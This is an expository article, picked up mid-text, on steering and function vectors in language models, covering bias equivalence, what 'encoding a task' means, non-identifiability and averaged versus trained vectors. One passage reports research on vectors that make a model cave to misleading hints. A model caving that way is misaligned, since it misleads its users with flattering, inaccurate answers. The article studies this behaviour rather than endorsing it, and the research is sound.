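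This weakens the argument from size in BitFit's case. BitFit also trains the bias of every hidden unit, and the smaller BERT has 36,864 of these in its MLPs, more than the image network had. Training that many biases can be enough to learn a new task from random features, so their number alone isn't evidence that BERT had its abilities before BitFit. But the image tasks are much simpler than GLUE, and BERT's units are spread over twelve layers. Running BitFit on a BERT with random weights would be a more direct test.

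The result doesn't apply to steering vectors, which can't set each hidden unit's threshold separately. Frozen weights can also limit what bias training achieves. In recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each step, bias training failed to produce a certain oscillation when the random weights were too small, while full training succeeded at every weight scale tested.

Trained prefixes are similarly powerful but limited. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that they can steer even untrained networks very effectively. But when a network was pretrained on coins of every possible bias, no prefix could make it predict optimally on data from a mixture of just two coins. A prefix sets the network's starting state but doesn't change how the network updates that state after each flip, whereas fine-tuning the weights can. A constant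 offset acts at every step and can alter the update, so this limit may not apply to it.

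## What it means to say that a vector encodes a task

Todd and colleagues averaged the activations of GPT-J, an open language model, at the last token of prompts that demonstrate antonyms. When they added this average at layer 12 while the model read a new word without any examples, the model gave the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. They took this to suggest that the average "does encode the antonym task". Saying that a vector encodes a task can mean at least four things, and this result supports some of them much better than others.

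| Claim | What it asserts about the vector v | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Label | An observer can tell from v which task it belongs to | Vectors for different tasks look alike |
| State | The model itself writes v when a prompt sets the task, and later layers use that value to decide what to compute | No task prompt produces such a value, or later layers don't use it that way |
| Selector | Adding v makes the model run a procedure stored in its weights | v only favours certain words, whatever the input |
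| Program | v contains the procedure | The procedure is in the weights |

The four meanings are easy to confuse because machine learning uses the word "representation" for almost any activation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites the philosopher Ramsey's complaint that this makes the word meaningless, since every step between input and output then counts as a representation. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables behaviour that persists when conditions change slightly, and the state helps cause that behaviour. The state claim requires all four conditions, whereas a label has to meet only the first.

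### Antonyms and translation under the four claims

The label claim is the easiest to satisfy. Todd and colleagues passed each function vector through GPT-J's output matrix, and the top words for the antonym vector were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". A reader could probably guess the task from that list. The top tokens for the English-to-French vector were nonsense, but an observer with a catalogue of vectors could still look up its task. The lookup would work just as well if the vectors were random numbers, so showing that a vector is a label in this weak sense shows very little.

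A failure to decode the answer with the logit lens doesn't refute the label claim either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found that in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, a function vector worked although the lens could not decode the correct answer from the unsteered model's activations. But the lens was used to test for the answer, such as "cold" after "hot", and activations can differ between antonym and translation prompts without containing the answer.

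A better test is whether a classifier can identify the task from activations it wasn't trained on. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to tell 14 tasks apart from the activations of Google's Gemma 3 models. The prompts were lists of questions and answers, marked "Q:" and "A:". Once a prompt contained at least one full example, the classifiers were almost always right at every formatting token the researchers tried. If the tasks are equally common, a perfect classifier recovers log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits, which is all the information about which of the 14 tasks the prompt sets.

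The same experiments show how far a label is from a state. Li, Campbell and colleagues copied activations from prompts with examples into prompts without any, overwriting the activation at the matching token. When they copied the colon just before the answer, the model did the task. When they copied other formatting tokens, accuracy was close to zero on most tasks, even though a classifier could identify the task from those same activations. (Some of these activations worked in part when the researchers moved them to the final colon, so the place of insertion matters too.)

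The state claim also requires later layers to use the value for what it represents. In Yetman's example, a person can use a map of Toronto to navigate or to soak up spilled milk, but only navigating depends on what the map shows. Shih and colleagues built a case that clearly meets this requirement. They fine-tuned a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, then changed the internal value of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the changed value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after control edits. When the researchers replaced the next move, the result changed to match.

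The Spanish vector would need to pass a similar test. It leads to the right word for each English word, but Shih and colleagues found that it was 26 times as long as the change the model itself makes when a correct prompt replaces a scrambled one. There may also be no single value to look for. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a second kind of task representation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which mostly comes from different attention heads than function vectors do.

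The selector claim has the best support. The antonym vector is the same for every word, so each particular antonym must come from the word and the weights. Todd and colleagues also added the vector to ordinary sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", and the share of completions containing the antonym rose from 0.3% to 67.7%.

Adding a vector could produce some correct answers just by making a group of words, such as the names of capital cities, more likely. To check this, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that match a function vector only on its 100 top-scoring tokens.

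| Task | Function vector | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% |

Favouring the top words achieves very little for antonyms and translation, but it may explain much of the effect for capitals, so the evidence for a selector is weaker there.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* also reports that function vectors work best on tasks the model already does fairly well without examples or steering (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), and concludes that the vectors redirect existing capabilities. The correlations fit that conclusion, but they would also appear if some tasks were easier to get the model to do by any method.

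Carrying an operation from one set of symbols to another is harder. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, took the difference between a model's activations for "the number before 3" and "the number after 3". Adding this difference to the activation for "the letter after i" pushed the model from "j" towards "h". Of 36 planned combinations of prompt wording, symbols and operations, only this one passed on both halves of the data, but Shan could test at most 12 because the model didn't do the tasks underlying the others reliably enough. Shan computed a separate difference for every input, so even the successful case didn't use a constant offset.

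Todd and colleagues reject the program claim, and a rough count shows why it fails for translation. In Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary, naming one token takes about 17 bits, so a list of one-token translations for 10,000 English words takes about 170,000 bits. A steering vector for that model has 4,096 numbers, which hold only 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A shorter description might be enough if the model can already predict most of the translations, but then most of the dictionary is in the weights. The sentence vectors of Subramani and colleagues come closer to being programs, since each one determines the model's output word for word.

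### The deflationary argument

The bias equivalence suggests an argument against reading too much into successful steering:

1. Adding v at every position is the same as changing a bias.
2. A bias change that produces the behaviour of a task is a small fine-tune for that task.
3. A fine-tune can produce the behaviour without representing the task in the model's own terms.
4. So success at steering does not show that v encodes the task.

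The argument starts from the theorem that adding a fixed vector to a transformer's activations is a bias update. Xu and colleagues also use this theorem when they list steering, LoRA and direct weight tuning as updates to the same linear layer. As steering strength rises, the target trait levels off and the text gets worse, and they found the same pattern in the other two methods. This doesn't prove that the three work by the same mechanism, but it gives a reason beyond notation to call a steering vector a fine-tune.

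Todd and Shih's vectors don't quite meet that premise, because they act as biases applied only at the end of the prompt. The argument still applies to them, since such a bias can also produce the behaviour without matching anything the model itself computes.

Sinii and colleagues trained a last-layer vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B that improves the model's mathematics, mostly by making it start answers with "To". It would be odd to say that this vector represents mathematics or any particular method of solving problems.

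The argument mainly weakens the state claim. It barely weakens the selector claim, because a small fine-tune can also select a procedure, and correct answers on new words are direct evidence that some procedure is running. Todd and colleagues' conclusion about antonyms was therefore justified if read as a selector claim. But a detector for the task requires the state claim to be true, or at least requires the model's own activations to contain a label for the task, and steering doesn't test for either.

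In information theory, the information that v carries about the task is H(task) − H(task | v), the uncertainty about the task before seeing v minus the uncertainty after. Once v is stored in a bias, it is the same on every prompt, so seeing it removes no uncertainty about what the prompt asks for, and the difference is zero. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats the representation as a pattern of activations across many inputs, and a constant has no such pattern. A claim that v carries information about the task must therefore concern the original model's activations, or a set of vectors from which someone picks one for each task.

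### Why the stronger conclusion does not follow

The vector v may still encode the task. The small network from earlier swaps x_1 and x_2 when s, the third entry of its stream, equals 1. Suppose one version has an attention head before the swap that sets s to 1 whenever the prompt contains examples of swapping, and another version has no such head. On prompts without examples, adding (0, 0, 1) makes both versions swap, and it is the same bias change in both.

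The state claim is true in the version with the head, because the added vector is exactly what the model produces when a prompt demonstrates the task, and later units use it as the signal to swap. Without the head, no prompt ever produces that value, so the claim is false. Steering works perfectly in both versions, so its success doesn't show whether the claim is true.

### Objections

Any vector added at every position has a matching bias, even one copied directly from the model's own task state. The existence of that bias therefore can't tell us what v means, and it isn't a good reason to dismiss a steering vector as "just a bias". This doesn't refute the deflationary argument, which requires only a second explanation of why steering works, and fine-tuning provides one.

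The equivalence also holds in reverse, so bias-only tuning produces a steering vector. Gradient descent may well find the same value that the model computes when given task prompts, because using that value could lower the loss. The trained bias may then encode the task as fully as any averaged vector does. A vector may therefore be both a small fine-tune and an encoding of the task. The argument here is only that a fine-tune need not represent the task.

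A third objection is that the steered model's outputs don't determine where v came from or how later layers use it. Two networks can compute the same function by different internal routes, so the function doesn't determine how either one uses v. Harding notes that some philosophical accounts of representation emphasise the mechanism that produces a state, while others emphasise the mechanism that consumes it. On either kind of account, the model's answers alone are not enough to establish whether v encodes a task.

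By the theorem, the steered model and the model with the changed bias have the same activations after block l, as well as the same answers, so later layers use v in exactly the same way in both. Any difference in what v means must come from its origin.

### One vector reached in three ways

Suppose three researchers work on the same layer of the same model. One averages activations on translation prompts, another trains a vector by gradient descent to produce Spanish, and the third draws numbers at random. By coincidence, all three get the same v and add it at every position, so their steered models are identical. Which of the four claims can then be true for one researcher and false for another?

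Whether the selector and program claims are true can't differ between the three cases, because it depends only on v and the weights, which are the same in each. If v makes the model run its translation procedure when a researcher computed v by averaging, it also does so when a researcher drew the same v at random.

The state claim, that the model writes v on translation prompts, is true or false regardless of how v was found. The method affects only the evidence for the claim. Obtaining v by averaging over translation prompts gives some reason to expect that the model writes something like v there, although averaging also picks up whatever else the prompts have in common. Obtaining v by training gives less reason, and drawing it at random gives none.

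Only the label claim can differ, because it is about information, which depends on how vectors vary with tasks. Repeating the averaging for 14 tasks would give vectors from which an observer could identify the task. Vectors drawn at random would carry no information about the task, even if one happened to produce Spanish. An observer who ran the steered model would learn the task in every case, but from the model's answers and not from v alone.

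Some theories of representation would give history a larger role. For the philosopher Nicholas Shea, representations are internal states that stand in an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, and that a system uses to perform a function. Learning, natural selection and similar processes help to explain why such systems arise. On this view, the trained vector might have the function of producing Spanish because it was kept in training for that effect, while the random vector has no function until somebody keeps it because it works. But the values that the model computes on its own prompts have their role because of pretraining, which is the same for all three researchers.

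### Many vectors with nearly the same effect

The three methods in the thought experiment produce the same vector, but in practice different vectors often produce nearly the same behaviour, a problem called non-identifiability. In GPT-2, some different vectors produce exactly the same behaviour, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries. Adding the same number c to every entry therefore doesn't change the input to any sublayer or to the output matrix, so the vectors v and v + (c, c, …, c) give the same probabilities on every text, however large c is.

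Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this freedom is very large. For a small coefficient α, adding v changes the next-token scores by approximately αJ(x)v, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the stream on prompt x. If J(x)v₀ = 0, then

J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v

and the two vectors have the same effect to this order. The proof has a gap, because J(x) changes with the prompt, so a v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Nor does anything guarantee that such a v₀ exists, since J(x) has many more rows than columns.

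Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that most directions are inert because activations from 200 prompts hardly vary along them. They acknowledge that they did not verify that low variation implies inertness, and a direction that the model rarely uses can still affect the output when a researcher pushes the activations along it.

Their experiments support a weaker claim, that models can score alike on a trait while making quite different predictions. The researchers steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, then added a random vector at right angles to v. When the random vector had length one, the average trait score moved by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. The next-token scores were much less stable when the random vector was as long as v. It moved them 54% to 84% as far as v had in Llama, and 85% to 105% as far in Qwen.

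Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with an unrelated random vector of the same length changed the next-token scores even more than adding a perpendicular vector of that length to v. This is expected, because in a space with thousands of dimensions the replacement changes the vector by about √2 times as much as the addition does. If all directions affected the scores equally, the score change from the addition would be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 times the change from the replacement. In Qwen, this ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73. In Llama it was lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, because v moved the scores more than a random vector did.

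They also compared mean-difference vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the resulting trait scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. But this comparison measures only the difference between the two steered models, which would also be small if neither vector had much effect.

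*Steerable but Not Decodable* also cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induce the same behaviour. Vectors therefore don't have to be similar to produce similar behaviour, but this doesn't prove that the model has 800 separate codes for the behaviour. Even if a single direction were responsible, 800 mutually orthogonal vectors could each have a cosine similarity of up to 1/√800 ≈ 0.035 with it, and each could produce the behaviour if it were long enough.

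Different vectors can steer a model identically, so successful steering doesn't show that v is the one direction the model uses for the task. This non-identifiability also makes cosine similarity a poor measure of whether two steering vectors do the same thing, and it undermines the inference that a vector that steers well will detect the task well. A detector based on v computes v·h for each activation h. In GPT-2, adding a constant c to every entry of v doesn't change how it steers, but it adds c times the sum of h's entries to the detector's output, so the original and modified vectors can rank the same prompts in a different order.

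Researchers can still test the state claim, because they can measure which values the model writes on its own prompts, even if other vectors would have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath likewise describe the limitation as "representational, not functional".

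## Vectors averaged from activations and vectors found by training

In the thought experiment, averaging and training happened to produce the same vector, but in practice they usually produce different ones. Researchers often treat the two as different kinds of thing because of how they were made, with a trained vector seen as a small fine-tune and an averaged vector as part of the model's own activity. Hendel and colleagues, for example, contrast their task vectors with soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed in front of the text, because the model computes a task vector while reading a prompt, without fine-tuning.

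The theorem applies to any fixed vector, whether researchers average it from activations or find it by training. The vector's origin can therefore matter only as evidence for the state claim, and the strength of that evidence depends on how researchers construct the vector.

### Four recipes

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. A researcher collects two sets of texts that differ in one property, such as true and false answers to the same questions. The model reads all of them, and the researcher records its activation at one layer and one token, usually the last. The steering vector is

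v = mean activation on the target texts − mean activation on the other texts

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels in the subtraction.

Hendel and colleagues run the model on a prompt with demonstrations that ends in a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and save the activation at the final arrow after layer L. They then run the model on a new word and an arrow, without demonstrations, and replace the arrow's activation at layer L with the saved one. The dummy query keeps information about the new word out of the vector. Over 18 tasks, the procedure kept 80–90% of the accuracy that demonstrations give, while the models reached 10–20% with neither demonstrations nor a vector.

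Todd and colleagues build a function vector from individual attention heads:

1. For each head, average its output at the last token over prompts that demonstrate the task.
2. Run the model on a prompt with scrambled pairs, replace one head's output with that average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Average this rise over many prompts and all tasks, and rank the heads by it.
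4. Add up the average outputs of the top heads for the chosen task.

Todd and colleagues used ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. The table compares the resulting vector with the average of the whole activation at the same layer. It covers six tasks and only test words the model gets right after ten demonstrations.

| | No examples | Scrambled examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J alone | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| With the layer average | 9.5% | 79.5% |
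| With the function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |

Gradient training doesn't need demonstrations, only inputs with correct answers. The researcher freezes the model, adds a vector v at the chosen place, and computes a loss such as

L(v) = −log p(correct answer | prompt, v)

Each training step moves v slightly against the gradient of this loss. Sinii and colleagues replaced the loss with a reward for correct solutions, but the procedure is otherwise similar.

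### Averaging as a fitting problem

The difference of means is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Suppose the activations h on one set of texts have mean μ, and those on the target set have mean μ′. Consider every edit of the form Wh + b that moves the first mean onto the second, so that Wμ + b = μ′. Substituting b = μ′ − Wμ, we find that the edit changes h by

(W − I)(h − μ) + (μ′ − μ)

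The first term averages to zero, so the average squared size of the change is

E‖(W − I)(h − μ)‖² + ‖μ′ − μ‖²

The last term doesn't depend on W, and the other term is zero when W = I. The smallest edit that matches the means is therefore to add μ′ − μ. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Representation Surgery* and offered it as a justification for steering vectors.

Gradient descent can reach the same vector. Take the loss ½E‖h + v − h′‖², where h′ is an activation from the target set. Its gradient is v + μ − μ′, so one step from v = 0 with a learning rate of 1 gives exactly μ′ − μ. In this sense an averaged vector is a trained vector, but it is trained to match activations, and the loss doesn't depend on the model's answers.

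Singh and colleagues also derived the smallest edit that matches both the means and the covariances, which describe how the activations spread around their means. That edit generally needs a matrix, so changing a bias can't reproduce it. On GPT-2 Large, matching the means cut the share of toxic continuations from 25% to 16%, and matching the covariances as well cut it to 9%, with some loss of fluency. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) notes that difference-of-means steering implicitly assumes equal covariances. Singh and colleagues also shifted only activations closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one, so even their mean-matching edit was a gated vector rather than a constant offset.

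Vectors taken from probes are also hard to classify as either averaged or trained. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on activations, here to tell true answers from false ones. For an activation x, it outputs p = sigmoid(θ·x), its estimated probability that the answer is true. The gradient of log p with respect to x is (1 − p)θ, so Li and colleagues describe steering along the probe's weights θ as one gradient step that raises p. But this is the gradient of the probe's score, and the probe doesn't use the text the model goes on to write.

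### Fitting by selection

Most recipes for averaged vectors use the model's answers at some point, because researchers have to choose where and how strongly to steer. Hendel and colleagues tried different layers and kept the one with the best accuracy on a development set. Li and colleagues chose the number of heads and the steering strength by comparing scores on TruthfulQA. Todd and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer to choose which heads contribute to the vector.

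Choosing a layer or a set of heads involves far less fitting than gradient training does. Choosing one of 32 layers takes 5 bits, and choosing ten of GPT-J's 448 heads takes about 66 bits, with the same ten used for every task. A trained vector in Llama-3.1-8B can hold 65,536 bits. But a small amount of fitting can have a large effect, as it did when Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers, or 208 bits. In GPT-J, the function vector raises accuracy on prompts without examples by 52 points, compared with 4 for the layer average. Some of that difference may come simply from leaving out the rest of the activation, but the method also selects heads by their effect on answers.

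Ranking the heads by another criterion would give a different vector. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads once by their effect on the correct answer and once by how consistently their activity reflects a concept. The top 20 heads on the two lists barely overlapped, although both kinds of head sit in similar layers. Choosing heads by their effect on the answer therefore misses most of the heads that represent the concept most consistently.

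*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines a task vector as an internal embedding that encodes the task. It counts the vector as successfully formed if inserting it brings accuracy close to that with demonstrations and above that with a bare prompt. Because this test uses steering success to decide whether a vector encodes the task, that success can't also be independent evidence of the encoding.

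A researcher can drop heads, change layers or rescale an averaged vector, but the vector is still built from averages of the model's own activations. Gradient training, by contrast, can point v in any direction that lowers the loss, including directions the model never uses on its own.

### A good detector can be a poor steering vector

Li and colleagues compared several directions for making LLaMA-7B more truthful, using the best strength for each. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) finds a direction from pairs of statements without labels showing which one is true. The score is higher when answers are both true and informative, and the last column measures how much steering changes the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

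| Direction | Strength α | Score | Shift in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The random direction barely helped, so the improvement depends on direction and not just on disturbing the heads. But the comparison isn't quite even, because Li and colleagues multiply each direction by the standard deviation of the activations along it. Vectors with the same α can therefore have different lengths, and the random ones changed the model's predictions much less.

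The difference of means beat the probe by 7.5 points, which is more surprising because gradient descent had trained the probe to separate true from false. A probe gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little, because a small difference is easier to detect there. Suppose the two means differ by (1, 0.2), and the activations are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 0.01 in the two coordinates. The best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance in that coordinate, so its weights point along (1, 20). That direction is about 76 degrees away from the difference of means, and steering along it would mostly change the second coordinate, in which the means for true and false answers differ by only 0.2.

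Averaging also did well against ordinary fine-tuning when data were scarce. In a separate test with 5% of the questions, Inference-Time Intervention scored 43.5%, while fine-tuning all of LLaMA-7B's parameters gave 36.1%. But none of the steering directions in these tests were trained on the model's own answers.

### What training on answers adds

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*. They trained vectors to raise the probability of the correct answer on seven tasks, including antonyms, capitals, film-review sentiment and textual entailment. Their baselines were function vectors and Hendel's task vectors, which they write as the difference between the activation with demonstrations and the activation without them. The table gives average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, which reaches just under 80% with ordinary demonstrations.

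| Where the vector enters | Task vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |
| Last token, prompt with demonstrations | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

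At the last token of layer 16, training more than doubles accuracy. The trained vector also works at the fourth token, where the averaged vectors fail. In a prompt with demonstrations, the fourth token comes before most of them, so its activation can't contain much information about the task for averaging to extract. Training can find a shift that later tokens pick up through attention, even if the model hasn't represented the task at that position.

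This flexibility fits the description of a trained vector as a small fine-tune. On film reviews, a single trained vector at the first layer reached 92.9%, compared with 91.6% for a rank-1 LoRA that had twice as many trained parameters. (Both averages in the table and this result come from vectors that act at chosen tokens, so the matching bias would need a switch.)

Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their vectors encode stable task representations, because five training runs on the same task gave closely aligned vectors, while vectors for different tasks pointed in different directions. These results support the label claim, but they don't show that the model produces the same vector when a prompt sets the task.

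SNLI and RTE were an exception to this pattern. In both tasks, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in this setup it answers "true" or "false". Their vectors were moderately aligned, and the SNLI vector gave 46.2% accuracy on RTE but at most 1.3% on the other tasks. Yang and colleagues infer that a vector's direction depends strongly on the task's answer words. The RTE accuracy supports this more than it supports a transfer of reasoning, because guessing between two equally common answers would give 50%.

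Their analysis of film reviews points the same way. They fitted a matrix M that predicts how a vector added at some layer changes the final activation, and used it to build a substitute

w = Mᵀ(u₊ + u₋)

where u₊ and u₋ are the rows of the output matrix for "positive" and "negative". They rescaled w to the length of the trained vector, and at most layers the two gave similar accuracy. Since w is built to raise both words, any preference it gives to one of them is the same for every review. The model's own reading of the review must therefore decide between them, and the vector mainly has to make the model answer with one of the two words.

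A mostly linear effect is enough for this task, but it wouldn't be enough for antonyms or the Spanish vector. Yang and colleagues ran the analysis only on film reviews, so it doesn't show that trained vectors work this way in general.

The matrix M also explains why the logit lens can miss what a vector does. Vectors trained for early layers decoded to unrelated words, while those for late layers decoded to words about the task. Yang and colleagues separated M into a rotation and a stretch, and the early vectors also decoded to task words after only the rotation was applied. Attention heads account for much of this change. Passing a vector through the value and output matrices of all later heads and steering with the sum of the results restored much of the gain in accuracy. A similar reconstruction through the MLPs restored far less.

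### Fine-tunes that act like steering vectors

Ordinary fine-tuning can change activations differently on every token, but it doesn't always do so. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks that lead to surprisingly broad generalisation. For example, after training to pick the risky option in many scenarios, the model also describes itself as risk-taking. They used a rank-64 LoRA on one MLP matrix, which could have added vectors in 64 independent directions.

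The LoRA mostly added vectors along a single direction. Wang and colleagues recorded what it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these vectors had cosine similarities close to 1 in absolute value. The vectors could still differ in length and sign, so this doesn't show that the LoRA adds a constant offset. They tested that more directly by steering with the average of the added vectors. On a task where the model learns an unnamed function such as 3x + 2 from examples and then has to describe it, the averaged vector matched the LoRA in early layers, though its results varied more and generalised less well.

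They also trained steering vectors for these tasks from scratch, and suggest that both methods find a representation of the concept that the base model already has. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the obvious candidate for that representation, an averaged vector computed as the mean activation on the function's real name minus the activation on its codename. Vectors from different training runs also had low similarity with each other. Different vectors can have the same effect, so these results don't refute the suggestion, but they don't support the idea that training finds one particular direction. Yang's training runs agreed much more closely, so how consistently training finds the same direction evidently depends on the task and setup.

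Fine-tuning can also leave an offset in a model's activations on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. They ran both versions on 10,000 web texts, subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five token positions.

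These averages revealed what the models had been trained on. Adding one to the activations at every token in a model trained to love cats led it to include a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista. An agent based on GPT-5, given the decoded words and steered texts and allowed to send five prompts to each pair of models, identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without those words and texts managed 39%, even with 50 prompts.

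Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting towards baking on every input. To test this, they took the fine-tuned model's activation at each token and replaced its component along the average difference with the original model's component. The loss rose on the training texts in all three models they tested, and it fell on web text in two of them. In those two models, the shift helped on the training texts and hurt on web text, as overfitting predicts. But the replacement removes everything fine-tuning changed along that direction, including any part that varies from text to text, so the test doesn't isolate a constant offset.

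The effect also depends on narrow data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably, and broad chat training left few or none. So fine-tuning doesn't always produce a strong constant offset, but it tends to when such an offset would lower the loss on every example.

These vectors involve both averaging and training. Minder and colleagues computed them by subtracting mean activations, without training the vectors themselves, but the differences they measured came from fine-tuning. Obtaining a vector by averaging therefore doesn't show that it reflects something the model could do before fine-tuning. The cat vector was obtained this way, and the model had no such preference until it was fine-tuned.

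### The same behaviour from fine-tuning and from context

*Many Biases, One Circuit* compares its fine-tuning vector, which makes the base model give in to misleading hints ("caving"), with a context vector, which comes from the base model with its weights unchanged. To compute the context vector, the researchers put eight ordinary turns of dialogue before each question and subtracted the base model's mean activation without the dialogue from its mean activation with it.

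These prompts, too, contained no misleading hints. The researchers added each vector at the answer position, at layer 12 or 14. They also computed a second fine-tuning vector from generic prompts that were not multiple-choice questions.

| Vector added to the base model | Cosine with the fine-tuning vector | Rate of caving |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning vector | 1 | 0.87 and 0.88 |
| Context vector | 0.64 and 0.72 | 0.53 and 0.62 |
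| Fine-tuning vector from generic prompts | 0.70 and 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Random vector | – | 0.18 and 0.17 |

The context vector raised the rate above the base model's 0.18 by about half to two thirds as much as the fine-tuning vector did. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so cosines of 0.64 and 0.72 are far above chance. This is some evidence that fine-tuning moved the model partly towards a state it could already reach by reading a dialogue.

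But the researchers warn that the cosine alone is not very informative, because the vector from generic prompts had about the same cosine with the fine-tuning vector yet produced little caving. Such differences are possible because two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be at right angles to each other, and vectors that point the same way can differ in length.

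## Experiments that separate the two readings

Correct answers from a steered model are consistent with both readings. On the state reading, the steering vector reproduces a value that the model itself writes and uses for the task. On the bias reading, the vector is a small fine-tune that produces the right answers in some other way. The bias reading makes few firm predictions, because a fine-tune may happen to reproduce the model's own value. The useful experiments are therefore those that could produce a result that counts against the state reading, or one that would be a coincidence if the state reading were false.

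### A state that the model computes from

Shih and colleagues first used a puzzle where they knew what the internal state should be. A walk moves between four regions, each with two phases, for eight states in total. The prompt gives a starting state and a list of moves, and the model writes down the region and phase after every move. The region depends only on which moves have been made, but the phase also depends on their order, so the model has to track the phase. They built two versions from the mathematical groups Q8 and D8, which have different rules for the phase, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on each.

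They then edited the activation at the token that states the current phase:

z becomes z + Π(μ(s′) − μ(s))

Here s is the written state, s′ is the state with the same region and the other phase, μ is the model's mean activation in a state, and Π projects the difference onto a chosen 16-dimensional subspace. After the edit, the text still showed the old phase, but the activation matched the new one. On puzzles where the two phases lead to different next states, the model continued from the edited phase 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% in D8, compared with about 2% after control edits in random or orthogonal directions.

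An edit that only pushed the model towards one answer could also score well here. To rule this out, Shih and colleagues kept the edit and replaced the next move with one that leads to the other phase. The model's answer changed with the move, and the phase that fitted the actual move led by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8. In another test, they copied in an activation from a real puzzle whose continuation conflicted with the current move. The model followed the current move 80% of the time in Q8 and 90% in D8, and otherwise gave the continuation from the copied puzzle. When the model wrote the whole sequence itself, the edit's effect usually lasted through to the final answer.

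The same experiment shows that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use. A linear probe read the current phase from the edited token with perfect accuracy in three versions of the model: the original, one fine-tuned only on final answers, and one fine-tuned to write every intermediate state. This was expected, since the token itself names the phase. But only the model trained on intermediate states computed its next step from the edited value, while the other two stayed at chance. The result also held in Mistral-7B, with 93% and 94% agreement.

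Shih and colleagues also steered the Q8 model with a function vector, adding it to change the phase in one direction and subtracting it to change the phase in the other. This produced the intended next state on 64% of new puzzles, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But the vector was about 2.2 times as long as the direct edit, and the median cosine similarity between the two was only 0.25. Only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vector does not directly write the state they had found.

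Their numbers are also consistent with a partial write, however. Multiplying the two medians, 2.19 × 0.254 ≈ 0.56, suggests that the vector typically has a component along the direct edit that is more than half as large as the edit itself. A random direction in this model's 3,584 dimensions would have only about 0.4% of its squared length in the subspace. The model may be responding only to the vector's component along the edit. Steering again with that component removed would test this, but Shih and colleagues don't report doing so.

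### Function vectors at natural scale

For translation or past tense, nobody knows the state or the rule for updating it, so Shih and colleagues tested a weaker consequence of the state reading. If a function vector recreates the value that a correct prompt produces at some layer, then copying that value into another run should work. Adding the vector, scaled to the size of the change the model makes, should also work.

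The experiment used English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B and past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 new prompts for each. Every prompt had a correct version and a version with the same words in scrambled pairs. At the last token of the prompt, the median distance between the model's activations on the two versions was 0.78 in Llama and 2.74 in Qwen. This distance is the natural scale for judging the function vectors, whose lengths were 20.22 in Llama and 210.80 in Qwen, or 26 and 77 times the median distance.

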